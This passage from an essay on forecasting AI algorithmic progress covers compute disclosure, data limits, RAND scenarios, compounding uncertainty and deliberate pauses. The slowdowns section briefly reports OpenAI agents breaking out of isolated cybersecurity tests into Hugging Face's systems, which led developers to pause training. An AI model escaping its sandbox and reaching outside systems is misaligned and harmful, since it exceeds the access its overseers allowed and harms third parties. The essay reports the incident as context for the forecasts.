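Forecasters today have more data than Cotra had, but since 2024 leading developers have mostly not disclosed how much compute they used to train their closed models. If a new generation of models shows a 15-fold rise in effective compute after a year, and training compute rose fivefold, then algorithmic efficiency tripled. But if outsiders' estimate of the growth in training compute is off by a factor of two in either direction, the true efficiency gain could be from 1.5x to 6x. Over four years, those two rates would compound to about 5x and 1,300x.

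Capability is also hard to track over long periods, because a benchmark stops registering progress once the best models get nearly everything right. A long series therefore has to combine several tests, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason usable data are so scarce. The AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue as measures partly because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. But revenue depends on prices and on how much compute a company sells to customers, as well as on what its models can do.

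The source of the gains can also change, as it did when developers turned from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Forecasters could miss such a change if they extend the pre-training trend, or they could mistake the first large gains from reinforcement learning for the new normal rate. The AI Futures Project now doubts that a single number for training compute can determine a model's capability.

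A shortage of data could cause the next change in the rate. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can make up for this in mathematics and programming by learning from their own successful attempts, but less easily in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from the physical world.

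In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) built three scenarios around this problem. The scenarios depend on whether developers can produce enough good training data, for example by generating it or pruning what they have, and on whether new algorithms can learn more from that data.

| | What limits progress | Likely result |
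| --- | --- | --- |
| Data limits bind | Developers can't get enough additional data to keep scaling efficiently | Small, specialised systems dominate the market |
| Algorithms fail to scale | Data is available, but new algorithms can't turn it into large gains | Work on large models continues, but small systems dominate |
| Algorithms keep advancing | Neither | Ever-larger models remain important |

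The scenarios concern which models will be useful, so they don't translate directly into rates. In either of the first two, the compute needed for today's capabilities could keep falling while the frontier advanced slowly. A forecast based on the historical rate could then be right about catch-up progress but badly wrong about frontier progress. Reasoning models have since made the first scenario less likely for programming and mathematics, where generated data works well. They are weaker evidence against it in other fields.

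### Jumps and inputs that move apart

In the MIT retraining experiments, two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gained over a decade. If large innovations are that rare, an average rate can be correct for the past as a whole and still be wrong for almost every period of a few years.

When large innovations are rare, a forecast based on the long-run average can be far from every possible outcome. Suppose small improvements raise efficiency 1.5x a year and, on average once every four years, someone finds an innovation worth 10x. The long-run average is then about 2.7x a year, or 19x over three years. But there is a 47% chance that no large innovation arrives in those three years, for a gain of only 3.4x. There is a 35% chance of exactly one, for a gain of 34x, and a 17% chance of two or more, for a gain of at least 340x.

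Scale-dependent improvements also make forecasting harder, because their gains arrive gradually as training runs grow. Progress from one idea can look smooth for years, so forecasters may not notice that researchers have found no new ones.

The inputs to research, which used to grow together, are also starting to grow at different rates, so explanations that fit the past equally well now lead to different forecasts. One forecaster might attribute the whole 3x annual efficiency gain to research effort, while another might attribute half of it, in log points, to larger training runs making better use of old methods. If training runs stopped growing but research effort kept rising at its old pace, the first would still predict 3x a year, while the second would predict an immediate drop to 1.7x. Over four years, these rates would compound to 81x and 9x.

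Whitfill and colleagues' forecast that slower compute growth will cause long delays depends on one such reading of the history. Chan and colleagues start from much the same past data but describe the opposite possibility. The pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI fully automated the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared.

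AI labour makes even the present rate harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project used to assume that today's pace was what human researchers would have achieved alone, but dropped this assumption because it thinks AI now contributes noticeably. If so, automation already accounts for some of the measured rate, and a model that added the whole effect of automation on top would count part of it twice.

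### How the error grows

Ho's post for Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year for the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If the rate is constant but unknown, the 80% interval for the total gain over three years is 2³ = 8x to 50³ = 125,000x.

The range would be narrower if the rate varied independently from year to year, because slow years would partly offset fast ones. The table is calculated on the assumption that the logarithm of the yearly factor follows a bell curve with the same 80% interval.

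| Years ahead | Constant but unknown rate | A new, independent rate each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2x to 50x | 2x to 50x |
| 2 | 4x to 2,500x | 10x to 970x |
| 3 | 8x to 125,000x | 62x to 16,000x |
| 5 | 32x to 310 million x | 2,700x to 3.7 million x |

The middle column is closer to the real situation. Ho's interval is wide mostly because nobody can measure the past rate well, and such measurement errors don't cancel out over time. If efficiency actually grows 3x a year and a forecaster believes it grows 10x, the forecast will be too high every year.

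The rate itself also varies from year to year, which adds to the uncertainty about its average. If the average could be anywhere from 2x to 50x a year, and each year deviates from it by up to a factor of two, the three-year range widens slightly, to between about 7x and 145,000x. It widens much more if changes in the rate persist, as they would if research moved to a less productive source of gains and stayed there.

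If the rate is fairly steady and most of the uncertainty is about its value, companies could quickly narrow the range of forecasts by publishing their own measurements. The range would stay wide even with a perfect record of the past if the rate changes erratically.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers and governments can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training, evaluation and tool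 use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A short pause barely changes the yearly growth rate. If all algorithmic progress stopped for two weeks, growth of 3x a year would fall to 2.9x, and a six-month stop would reduce it to 1.7x. The actual pauses affected only part of the research at some companies, and researchers could continue working with smaller models or analyse earlier results, so the effect should be smaller than that of a complete stop of the same length. But a pause on tool use also stops the most capable models from helping with research, which would slow progress more if those models were doing more of the work.

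Forecasters can't tell from historical growth rates when a company will pause or for how long. Pauses also distort the data that forecasters use. If a company trains a better model and doesn't release it, public benchmarks show no progress until the model comes out, when several months of gains appear at once.

The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before its later 2026 update, its forecasters had not been clear about this. Some had assumed it, while the published material implied the opposite. The change makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but predicting what will actually happen also requires a judgement about politics and company policy. The group's new simulation of training runs can help with part of this by estimating how a policy that restricts compute for AI development would change the pace.
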